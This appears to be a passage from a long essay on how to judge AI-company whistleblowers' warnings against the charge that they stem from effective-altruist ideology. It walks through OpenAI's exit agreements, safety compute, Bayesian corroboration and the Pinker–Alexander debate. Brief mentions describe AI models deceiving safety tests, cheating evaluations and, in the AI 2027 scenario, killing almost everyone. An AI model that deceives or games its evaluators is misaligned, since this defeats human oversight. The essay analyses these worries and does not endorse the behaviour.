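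After that, Kokotajlo's beliefs about AI were no longer relevant to whether OpenAI had used people's earned equity to keep them quiet. A reader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still accept the account, because a company executive signed the letter and the company apologized.

OpenAI's claim that it never took anyone's vested equity may also be true, since it would have had little occasion to do so if almost everyone signed. Kokotajlo took a large risk with his equity but apparently kept it. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented him without charge, later referred to its restoration.

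The documents did not settle how much Altman knew. Business Insider reported that he had signed incorporation documents in April 2023, which Vox saw as casting doubt on his denial, but he may have signed them without reading them closely. In a court declaration the following year, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about his knowledge of the practice. Markov by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor. But he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk's lawsuit succeeded. Markov's honesty and what he was in a position to know still matter on this point, because no published document shows what Altman knew.

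### The promised computing power

Leike's complaint about computing power is nearly as well supported, though by a different kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) publicly committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the team's work over four years.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that. They said that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips, and that Murati was involved in those decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

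These sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many saw the allocations themselves and how many heard about them from colleagues. They also disagreed about timing. Five backed Leike's account and said the shortage grew worse after the board crisis, while one said the team had faced it from the beginning.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it would get an equal share each year or a small share at first and most of the computing power in the fourth year. If OpenAI meant the latter, it had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, but that became hard to argue when the company disbanded the team after ten months. OpenAI could still have used the computing power for similar research elsewhere in the company, and it could answer the complaint by publishing how much it did use. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had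 secured by July 2023, so keeping it would have taken a smaller share of the company's total as it bought more chips.

### Safety tests and security

Kokotajlo's one specific allegation was weaker. He told the New York Times that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Kokotajlo was reporting what other people believed, and readers had good reason to wait for firmer evidence.

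Later evidence has supported the broader worry that OpenAI did not always complete its safety reviews. The New Yorker's reporters found that board members had considered the reviews of GPT-4 incomplete, according to daily.dev. Murati also testified about a skipped safety review, but she was describing a different event, so her testimony does not confirm what Kokotajlo said about Bing.

Aschenbrenner made a more detailed allegation in a podcast interview, which Mowshowitz summarised. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's secrets were poorly protected against Chinese espionage, and that he gave it to the board after a serious security incident. He said that human resources then gave him an official warning and that, when OpenAI later fired him, someone told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again.

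OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking information. He replied that he had removed the confidential parts of the document before sharing it with outside researchers. The memo, the written warning and the shared document would help readers judge between these accounts, but his past at the FTX Future Fund does not. Until those documents are public, the only detailed account of the dismissal is Aschenbrenner's own, and he has an obvious interest in how it sounds.

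### What happened to the judgments and forecasts

Leike's main claim was a professional judgment that OpenAI put products ahead of safety and was not on course to be ready for its next models. Altman and Brockman partly disagreed with him about which work mattered. They emphasised rigorous testing of the models the company was building, while Leike's team had also studied how to control systems that did not yet exist. A company could do more testing and less research on controlling future systems, and its executives could sincerely deny that safety had suffered.

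OpenAI's long-term AGI safety staff shrank. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on it remained. The figure is his estimate and would be easier to interpret alongside turnover in the rest of the company, but Goldman named eight further departures, including that of John Schulman, a co-founder. Kokotajlo said that people had not coordinated their exits and were "individually giving up". Some safety researchers moved to other teams where they could continue similar work, and OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. That October the company disbanded its AGI readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

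Kokotajlo and Saunders also criticized OpenAI's lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. In August 2024 they told the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints "do not seem in good faith". In April 2025 they were among twelve former employees who asked to file a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Goldman reported that the company answered that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and its mission would stay the same. The 2026 verdict did not resolve that dispute.

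The forecasts are the hardest claims to assess. OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records the group's estimate of up to a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe or extinction. That number does not appear in the letter, so nobody endorsed it by signing. No such catastrophe had happened by December 2026, but that is weak evidence against a forecast about systems that companies have yet to build.

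Forecasts of how soon AGI will arrive are easier to compare with events. In August 2024 Kokotajlo thought that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI, while Ng, Li and LeCun thought it was decades away. AI has improved very quickly since then, which counts against the critics' timetable and against the argument in Axios that the limits of 2024's AI tools made the doomers' scenarios far-fetched. It does not show that AGI will be disastrous, since someone could be right about the speed and still badly overestimate the danger. The document that OpenAI cited when it fired Aschenbrenner mentioned planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, dates that have not yet arrived.

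## The charge taken apart into separate arguments

Critics who answer a warning by calling the speaker an effective altruist usually don't explain why that would be a reason to ignore the warning. At least five different arguments could fill that gap. Each depends on different evidence, and some are much better than others.

In her letter, Ruiz, the imaginary engineer, accused her company of releasing a model six days before a required safety report arrived, doubted its tests for deception, and predicted that AI will probably kill most people within twenty years. Suppose she first heard about AI risk through effective altruism and once held a grant from an EA donor.

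### The five arguments

The argument from origins treats the source of a belief as proof that it is false:

1. Ruiz got her belief that AI is dangerous from effective altruism.
2. Beliefs that people get from effective altruism are false.
3. Therefore her warning is false.

The argument depends on premise 2, which is very hard to support. A critic would have to collect the claims that effective altruists have made about AI companies, check them, and show that most were wrong. The claims that outsiders have been able to check don't fit that pattern. OpenAI's own documents confirmed what Kokotajlo had said about its exit agreements, and the law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal found that the board had given its reasons accurately. Premise 1 may also be true of Ruiz's forecast but false of her other claims, since facts such as a release date don't come from reading philosophy.

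The argument from predisposition is about what Ruiz would have said if the facts had been different:

1. Ruiz would have given this warning whatever she had seen at the company.
2. A warning that someone would have given whatever they saw is no evidence of what they saw.
3. Therefore her warning is no evidence about the company.

Premise 2 is true. Nobody can learn whether there is a fire from a smoke alarm that rings all day. The likelihood ratio of a report is how many times as probable the report is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. If Ruiz would have made the same report whether or not her claim was true, the ratio is 1, and the report should not change her readers' confidence in the claim.

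The argument therefore depends on premise 1. A critic could support it with Ruiz's writing from before she joined, or by showing that people with her outlook give warnings wherever they work. The departures of 2024 count against that pattern. Sutskever feared advanced AI, but when he left OpenAI he said he was confident it would build AGI safely. Neel Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter and said he had nothing to warn about at his own employers. Premise 1 is most plausible for Ruiz's forecast, which she may have held before she joined, and least plausible for the six days.

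Critics can also argue that several warnings come from a single source:

1. Ruiz and four colleagues have given the same warning.
2. All five got it from one source, such as the same essays or the same colleague.
3. Five reports from one source deserve no more weight than one.
4. Therefore the five warnings deserve no more weight than one.

This argument depends on premise 2. The evidence for it would be a record of who saw what and who had talked to whom, like the questions in Sutskever's deposition that showed how much of his memo came from Murati. Warnings often take the form of signatures on a shared text. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. That number measures how many people agreed, not how many had separately observed something that worried them.

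Shared funding is weaker support for premise 2 than shared information. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) claims in its standfirst that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. If so, this would help explain why many organisations hold similar views about AI. But people funded by the same donor can still have seen different documents. Even when this argument succeeds, the warnings together still count as one warning, which somebody has to answer.

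The argument from a campaign is more political:

1. A well-funded network is trying to make the public fear AI.
2. Ruiz gave her warning as part of that effort.
3. Warnings that people give as part of a campaign are unreliable.
4. Therefore her warning is unreliable.

Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compares its "doomsayers" to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Critics who argue this way mostly offer evidence for premise 1, which is the easiest to establish because donors openly fund groups that publicise the dangers of AI. Premise 2 needs evidence connecting the network to the particular warning, such as a payment, a draft or a message about timing.

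Premise 3 is too strong. The people who campaigned against tobacco were organised and had a purpose, and they were right about smoking. But a campaign can choose whom the public hears from. If a network promotes every employee who resigns in alarm and ignores everyone who leaves contented, the public will overestimate how many insiders are alarmed. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people heard from are not a random sample of those who could have spoken. It is a good reason to ask the employees who left contented, but it doesn't change facts such as the date on Ruiz's safety report.

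The argument from interest is about who benefits:

1. Ruiz or her backers will gain if governments regulate AI.
2. People exaggerate a danger when they gain from others believing in it.
3. Therefore Ruiz has exaggerated the danger.

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng (2025) complains that companies training large models have pushed governments to put heavy burdens on their competitors, including those that let anyone download their models. He adds that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to excite investors. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) calls worrying about AI becoming intelligent "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy".

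These are complaints about companies and founders, and premise 1 is much less plausible for the employees who resign. Rules that protect Ruiz's former employer from competition don't benefit her unless she kept her shares, and if she kept them, she also loses money when her warning frightens investors. A critic might answer that she will now work for a safety charity whose donations rise with public alarm. That is possible, and her next employment contract would be evidence either way. Premise 2 describes a tendency at most, so even a large interest only makes exaggeration more likely.

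In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies to the version of the charge about companies. He cites a long discussion of AI risk between Dario Amodei, Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017 a policy adviser hired by Amodei suggested that OpenAI form a coalition with other AI companies to avoid an arms race. The adviser recalled that Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

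This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the fear to sell Anthropic's products. It is weaker evidence of why Anthropic supports a particular law in 2026, because a company can sincerely fear a technology and also prefer the rules that hurt its rivals most. It also helps critics who prefer the argument from predisposition, because the longer someone has held a belief, the less likely it is that either money or anything they saw at work explains it.

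### Judging a claim by where it came from

The argument from origins is a standard case of the genetic fallacy. How someone came to an idea often has no bearing on whether there are good reasons to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence about molecules, but chemists accept the ring because they have tested it.

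An ad hominem argument targets the person who makes a claim. The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote a 1998 book about such arguments, distinguished several kinds. An abusive ad hominem attacks the person's character. A circumstantial ad hominem points to a conflict between what the person says and how they live, as when a child tells a parent who smokes that the parent has no business advising against cigarettes. The child may be right that the parent is a hypocrite, and is mistaken only if they conclude that smoking is safe. Walton treated accusations of bias as a separate kind, although many textbooks call these circumstantial too.

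Critics often use a circumstantial ad hominem against AI staff, asking, for example, why Ruiz took a salary for building this technology if she thought it would kill everyone. It's a fair question. She might answer, as 80,000 Hours does, that much of the useful safety work happens inside the companies. If she has no good answer, readers may reasonably doubt that she believes her own forecast, but they would have no new reason to think that her company's tests for deception work.

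Walton thought some ad hominem arguments were legitimate. Lawyers question a witness's honesty and motives because the jury has to decide whether to take the witness's word. The mistake is to treat a reason for doubting a person as a refutation of what the person said. Most people who say "she's an effective altruist" about someone like Ruiz could say in their defense that they only meant to raise a doubt, but they should then be willing to say how much.

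### When origins do matter

The best defence of the ideology charge is that the origin of a belief sometimes should make a person less confident in it. Philosophers call arguments of this kind debunking arguments. Richard Joyce asks readers to imagine a pill that makes anyone who swallows it believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers that their belief came from such a pill should stop relying on that belief and look for evidence, even though Napoleon did lose.

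Guy Kahane set out the general form of these arguments in 2011. One premise gives the cause of a person's belief. The other is that this cause is "off-track", meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, whereas the conclusion of the argument from origins is that the belief is false. The pill-taker has lost a reason to believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, but has no new reason to believe that he won.

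Real cases are less clear than the pill. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people who had studied at Oxford in his day tended to accept a sharp distinction between sentences that are true by their meaning alone and sentences that are true because of how the world is, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Cohen had gone to Oxford, and after considering the arguments on both sides he still accepted the distinction. But it troubled him that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

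Someone who worries about AI could be in Cohen's position. Suppose two equally able researchers read the same papers. One moves into a house full of rationalists and comes to think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, while the other joins a start-up and puts the chance at 2 per cent. If this happens regularly, their friends explain the difference better than the papers do. A critic who could show such a pattern would have a good reason to discount both estimates.

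In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) makes a comic version of this argument. Greenwood imagines a world in which funders ignored aviation experts and instead paid young graduates and "oddball drone bloggers with creative facial hair" to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Greenwood has a serious point about money going to people who already believed in a danger, but mocking their appearance doesn't support it. The comparison also assumes that the danger from AI is just as far-fetched, even though AI companies are making their models more intelligent every few months and nobody is doing that with dogs.

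A debunking argument needs evidence that the belief came from an unreliable process, and membership of a community isn't enough. Reading an argument and finding it convincing is a normal way to learn something. Most people get their beliefs about vaccines or the climate from the people around them, and many of those beliefs are true. Later evidence can also justify a belief that was first formed for bad reasons. If Ruiz first feared deceptive AI because of a blog post and then watched a model cheat on tests she ran herself, the blog post is no longer her main reason.

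### Taking someone's word and weighing what they hand over

Ruiz's reliability matters to the extent that people have to take her claims on trust. If she says that an executive told her in a private meeting to ignore the missing report, readers have only her word, so they should ask whether she is honest, has a grudge, and was in the room. If she publishes the code for the deception tests, another specialist can run it, and whether it catches a deceptive model doesn't depend on who supplied it.

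Alexander made a similar point about the psychologist Steven Pinker. In a passage quoted on the page *Steven Pinker*, he described Pinker as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas, opinions, and arguments" and told readers to evaluate these instead of worrying about whether to respect him. This is good advice for arguments, which readers can check without knowing anything about Pinker, but bad advice for a witness's report of a private meeting, because the report's value depends on the witness's honesty and accurate observation.

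In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) argues that the history of the rationalist community, including what Duncan describes as abusive experiments and race science, matters because its alumni now ask for public trust on AI. That history can be relevant to whether the public should trust them, although the behaviour of some members is weak evidence about the honesty of another. It isn't relevant to an argument or document that doesn't depend on trust.

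Most warnings mix the two. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, a sceptical reply to Jacob Coxon's warning, Marcus (2026) separates what Coxon was in a position to know from what was speculation. Ruiz's judgment about the deception tests also falls between the two. Until another specialist has examined the tests, readers are relying partly on her skill.

Documents don't completely remove the need for trust. Ruiz could publish the date on the safety report but hold back an email in which the outside assessors approved the release a week earlier. A reader who knows that she dislikes the company has some reason to wonder what she left out. But the company has its own copy of any such email, so it can correct the story by publishing it and doesn't need to discuss her friends.

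### Sincerity and accuracy

People who defend insider warnings often point to what the speaker gave up. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and Alexander cites this in reply to the claim that AI safety is a corporate plot. The refusal is very good evidence that Kokotajlo was sincere, because few people risk that much money for something they don't believe. The argument that insiders warn out of self-interest therefore looks weak in his case.

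But sincere people can be badly wrong. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that Judgment Day would begin on 21 May. A large sacrifice shows that a person is confident, but not whether the confidence came from evidence.

An employee's sincerity is better evidence for what she saw than for what she predicts. If Ruiz is honest and saw both dates, she is probably right about the six days, because people seldom misread a date. But she could honestly predict that AI will kill most people within twenty years and still be wrong for many reasons. Kokotajlo's sacrifice therefore did more to support his account of the exit agreement than his view of how dangerous AGI will be.

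Any estimate of what an employee gave up by speaking out should also subtract what they gained. Someone who resigns publicly may lose shares but gain a book contract, a job at a charity or the admiration of friends. These gains are rarely worth nearly as much as equity in a leading AI company, but a critic is entitled to count them.

### The same arguments in reverse

Anyone who uses these arguments against worried employees has to accept them against confident ones. An engineer may have picked up his optimism from investors and colleagues who all believe that technology makes life better. Calling his optimism false for that reason would also be a genetic fallacy, though it would be just as reasonable to ask whether he would have felt differently at another company.

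The argument from predisposition is especially strong against official reassurances. Most spokespeople would say that the company behaved well whether or not it had, because that is their job, so an unsupported denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Silence from staff who own shares is not much more informative, particularly if they have signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

Reassurances can also share a single source. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return in 2023. They all signed the same text, many of them had a financial stake in the company, and the directors had shown the staff no evidence. Although the letter showed impressive loyalty, it was very weak evidence that Altman had been candid with his board.

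Johnston applies the argument from a campaign to the critics themselves. He collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common right after Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or to political groups that the AI industry supports. Around the same time, the White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism".

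Johnston's evidence shows that people with an interest in the outcome helped spread the charge, but it is weaker evidence that they coordinated. He searched for accounts that promoted these attacks, so his sample can't show what share of the reaction came from the industry. Critics with no contact with each other would also have posted more in a week when millions of people were reading about Coxon. He acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and that many of the groups warning about AI are well funded too. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics of the administration call its attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI. They may be right about the motive, but this repeats the argument from a campaign and doesn't show whether the administration's criticisms are true.

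The argument from interest usually applies more directly to confident insiders than to worried ones. Employees with shares gain when the public feels reassured, and so do investors such as Khosla. Sankar is an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to governments and armies. LeCun dismisses the fear of extinction and now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. But LeCun dismissed that fear before he had the company, and Alexander offers the same kind of defence for Amodei.

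People at rival companies have a narrower interest. Murati and Markov criticised Altman's honesty while working for competitors of OpenAI. A competitor gains if customers stop trusting OpenAI, but it gains much less, and may lose, if they conclude that all advanced AI is deadly. There is therefore more reason to discount a rival's accusations about one company than the same person's fears about the technology.

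### Critics who think the ties produce too little alarm

Some people who dislike EA's influence think it makes insiders too quiet. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have become too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let machines inherit the future, and that "humanists" should lead instead. In an essay in the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by how much wellbeing they produce, might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

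Such ties could keep people quiet, because employees who share friends and donors with the executives they would have to accuse may prefer to complain in private. Money strengthens the effect. Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to these causes, both invested in Anthropic. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its stock market listing will bring the movement billions of dollars. If that is correct, effective altruists have a large stake in a company that some of them might need to warn the public about.

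On this view, a warning about Anthropic from an employee with close EA ties deserves extra weight, because the ties gave that person a reason to say nothing. A warning about OpenAI from the same person would not deserve the same extra weight. Williams and the critics who think EA makes people exaggerate can both be right about different people or companies. To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to compare what employees with and without the ties reported about the same events at the same company.

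Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a broader criticism of the ideas behind AI companies. Gebru, a computer scientist, left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. Their 2024 paper in First Monday, *The TESCREAL bundle*, groups together transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials form the acronym. The less familiar of these are movements that hope technology will remake human beings and carry them, or their digital successors, into space. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that it motivates a race to build AGI that harms marginalised people.

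Gebru and Torres's paper makes two different arguments. The first is about the origins of these ideas in eugenics. That history may explain why some of these thinkers care so much about intelligence, but a forecast about AI is no less likely to be true because some of the people who influenced it held repugnant views. The second is that nobody has defined what an AGI is supposed to do, so engineers can't test whether one is safe in the way they test other products. Gebru and Torres would rather have systems built for specific tasks. This second argument is about the technology, and anyone can assess it without knowing the history of the ideas.

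AI companies can't easily use this critique against their own staff. Gebru and Torres think the enthusiasts who want to build AGI quickly and the doomers who fear it belong to the same tradition, so a chief executive who dismisses Ruiz as "TESCREAL" is probably dismissing himself too. Their critique also gives no one a reason to ignore Ruiz's complaint about the missing report. People who think AGI is an untestable product have more reason than most to care when a company skips a safety check.

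### Four tests for substitution

A reply can mention someone's ties, even rudely, without substituting a label for an answer. Four questions help to tell the difference.

One test of a reply is whether it names the claim it disputes. "Ruiz is a doomer" fails, because it could be a response to any of her three sentences or to something she never said. Gyges does much better in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, where a reader who disagrees can see exactly which claim to answer. Gyges writes out the view under attack in two steps: sufficiently advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and the only rational response is therefore a long or permanent ban. Gyges then rejects the first step, arguing that AI is roughly a normal science like physics or biology and is dangerous in similar ways, though perhaps more so.

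One test of a reply to a warning is whether it addresses the part that anyone can check. Ruiz's company could quickly publish the date of the safety report. If it discusses her forecast at length and never mentions the report, it has avoided the question that is easiest to answer.

Critics who discount a warning because of the employee's ties seldom say how large the discount should be. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the company did or did not release the model early, and would normally consider a report like Ruiz's nine times as likely if the accusation were true as if it were false. After reading her letter, the reader should be 90 per cent confident that she is right. If her ties make a false accusation more likely, so that the ratio is only three, the reader should be 75 per cent confident. That discount is substantial, but the accusation is still serious enough to investigate.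 Even without giving a number, critics could say whether they mean "check this first" or "ignore this entirely".

Readers can more easily judge whether critics apply the same rule to their own side when those critics disclose their connections. Rao begins *EA Safety* (2026), a critical essay about the movement, by describing nearly twenty years of friendships and shared readers with the rationalist community.

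A reply that fails the first two questions is substitution, because it doesn't answer the warning. One that fails only the other questions still answers it, though perhaps unfairly or imprecisely.

### The exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

Pinker and Alexander argued about AI in public between September and November 2026. Neither works for an AI company, so they were not arguing about an insider's warning. But Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast from the research group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, and much of the quarrel was about whether Pinker had attacked the people who worry about AI or what they worry about. They had been on good terms. In his 2021 post *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, Pinker rated Alexander's essays above 99 per cent of opinion pieces in the mainstream media.

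On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that the worriers fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, apologised for any inadvertent offence and denied ever calling Alexander names. He wrote that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person", and repeated that he found most doomer scenarios preposterous.

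The remarks Alexander complained about are plainly about people, and they fail all four tests, whoever made them. They don't identify a claim about AI, check anything, or show how much a person's sex or living arrangements should reduce anyone's confidence. If the remark about men were applied evenly, it would also discount Pinker's view that the danger is small.

Pinker's letter is mostly about AI. He argued that the doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He identified a premise and gave a reason for rejecting it. His argument doesn't depend on anyone's ties, so he didn't need to say how much those ties should reduce trust in a warning.

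In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) quoted that argument in full before answering it. He wrote that, whatever intelligence is, each generation of AI has had more of it than the last, and nobody has a good reason to think the improvement will stop just short of human ability. He cited studies that found a general factor of cognitive ability in rats, primates and birds as well as people, and noted that the AI models best at translation also tend to be the best at writing and forecasting.

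This is a strong answer to the claim that intelligence can't be compared or extrapolated, but a less complete one to Pinker's point about observation and experiment. A system could be better than people at every test and still need years of laboratory work to design a new weapon. One of the two men's main disagreements is over how much that work would slow it down.

Alexander also went through Pinker's earlier predictions. In 2022, for example, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do it, and by the time Alexander wrote, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. These remarks are about a person, but they are relevant because Pinker was again forecasting what AI would be unable to do, and a person's record at a kind of forecast is good evidence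 about their next one. Pinker's record doesn't help settle whether a very capable AI would want to harm anybody.

The same rule would require someone to score the forecasts in *AI 2027*. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, began to do this by pointing out that its authors had called 2027 the most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away. He acknowledged that their median dates were later. But the 2027 date was for the arrival of AI that surpasses people, and the passage he quotes from the scenario has the AI killing almost everyone in mid-2030. The end of 2027 will therefore test the forecast of how soon such AI arrives, but not the forecast of extinction.

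Both men also said harsher things. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and imagined watching him squirm on a stage. Those were personal attacks, but Alexander said he would answer the arguments first, and he did, so he wasn't using the attacks as a substitute for a reply. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, reports that Pinker dismissed Alexander's estimate of a 25 to 30 per cent chance of extinction as "moods with decimal points". The complaint has some merit, because no established method produces such a number. But "preposterous" also expresses a very low probability, and Pinker has no established method for that either.

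Robbins, writing in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, observes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Robbins also lists liability and payment for harm among the safeguards Pinker wants. A sceptic with those views could find Ruiz's forecast absurd but would still need her first sentence, because a court can't hold a company liable for releasing a model too early if nobody reports the date.

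## When shared ties weaken corroboration

One argument behind the ideology charge is that several warnings may come from a single source, in which case the later ones add little to the first. Simple probability shows that the amount they add depends much more on how people learned what they are reporting than on what they think about AI.

### How independent reports add up

Two reports are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning of one does not change how likely the other is. We have to take the truth into account because good witnesses tend to agree. If Ruiz's company did release its model six days before the safety report arrived, several engineers may say so because it happened. Their reports are independent if nothing else connects them, so if the company did not do this, one engineer's false accusation would not make another more likely.

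Write C for a claim, and R1 and R2 for two people's reports of it. P(R1 | C) is the probability that the first person makes the report if the claim is true, and P(R1 | not C) is the probability that they make it if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing one's confidence in response to evidence, tells a reader to multiply the odds on C by the likelihood ratio of whatever they have learned. For the two reports together, that ratio is

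P(R1 and R2 | C) ÷ P(R1 and R2 | not C)

If the reports are independent, the probability of getting both is the probability of the first times the probability of the second. This is so whether C is true or false, which means the ratio splits into two:

[P(R1 | C) ÷ P(R1 | not C)] × [P(R2 | C) ÷ P(R2 | not C)]

The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply, and a third or a tenth report multiplies the odds again in the same way.

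Suppose that before hearing any warning, a reader gives the claim a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Each employee would make the report with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. The first report triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. A second independent report raises them to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent, and a third to 27 to 9, or 75 per cent. Together, the three reports make an unlikely claim probable, even though none of the employees is an especially good witness.

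If the second and third employees only repeat what the first one told them, they would say the same thing whether or not it was true. So once the reader has heard the first report, the other two have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader's confidence stays at 25 per cent.

Readers usually don't know whether witnesses share a source. Suppose there is an even chance that they do. If the claim is true, three independent employees all report it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, while three who share a source all report it with probability 0.6. These average 0.408. If the claim is false, the two probabilities are 0.008 and 0.2, which average 0.104. Dividing 0.408 by 0.104 gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, which leaves the reader about 30 per cent confident in the claim.

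The answer is much lower than the midpoint between 25 and 75 that many people would expect, because the agreement is itself a sign of a shared source. Three independent employees like these would seldom all speak up, whereas employees who share a source all speak up if one does. After hearing all three, the reader should put the chance of a shared source at about 89 per cent. Even if the reader started with a one in ten chance of a shared source, the three reports would bring their confidence to 51 per cent instead of 75.

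A critic can considerably weaken a group of warnings by raising a reasonable suspicion that they came from one source, even without proof. A journalist or investigator can often remove that suspicion by asking each employee how they know. If all three found out separately, the reader's confidence should return to 75 per cent.

Silence can also be evidence. Suppose a fourth employee was just as well placed to notice the early release but says nothing, and that this silence has a probability of 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. The silence halves the odds that the claim is true, so the reader's confidence falls from 75 to 60 per cent. A reader who hears only from the people who complained will miss this selection effect. The calculation assumes the fourth employee was free to talk, unlike someone bound by OpenAI's old exit papers.

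### Agreement among people who learned from each other

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who got a belief from someone else can add any support to it. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) considered a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. They will repeat what the guru says whether it is true or false, so their agreement adds no support, however many of them there are.

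Goldman then showed that a follower's agreement can add no evidence even if she doesn't always agree with the guru. She might agree only 80 per cent of the time, or only 40 per cent, but if she is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right, her agreement still has a likelihood ratio of 1. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A follower's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the guru is right.

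According to Goldman, a second person's agreement can add support in two ways. She might find out for herself, as a second eyewitness does. Or she might start from the other person's reasons, think of objections the other person never considered, and find that they fail. An AI researcher who learned about deceptive machines from Yudkowsky's essays could add some support in the second way if she then spent a year looking for flaws in the argument, but not if she simply accepted it.

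The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that when people know of no connection between two experts, they may assume there is none. Goldman disagreed, because experts in the same field often take ideas from the same third person. His objection surely applies to AI safety, a small field in which most people have read the same few authors.

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general. In their survey of the dispute, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt explain his reply with the example of a weather forecaster. Suppose several sensible people accept a forecaster's predictions because they know the forecaster's record. They may be bad at predicting the weather but good at choosing whom to believe about it, so their trust is evidence that the forecaster is reliable. Similarly, if an engineer who has worked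 beside Ruiz for years believes her without checking, that trust is some evidence that she is reliable.

This reply is less helpful when the people choosing share a mistake. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of a later book by Coady, found his argument about experts persuasive but rejected a similar one about rumours. Coady thought that people pass on rumours they find plausible, so a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads. Alexandra answered that members of a group often find a claim plausible because it fits other false beliefs they hold. Anti-Semites in medieval Europe, for example, found stories of Jews murdering Christian children plausible for this reason. The spread of such a story within the group is no reason to believe it.

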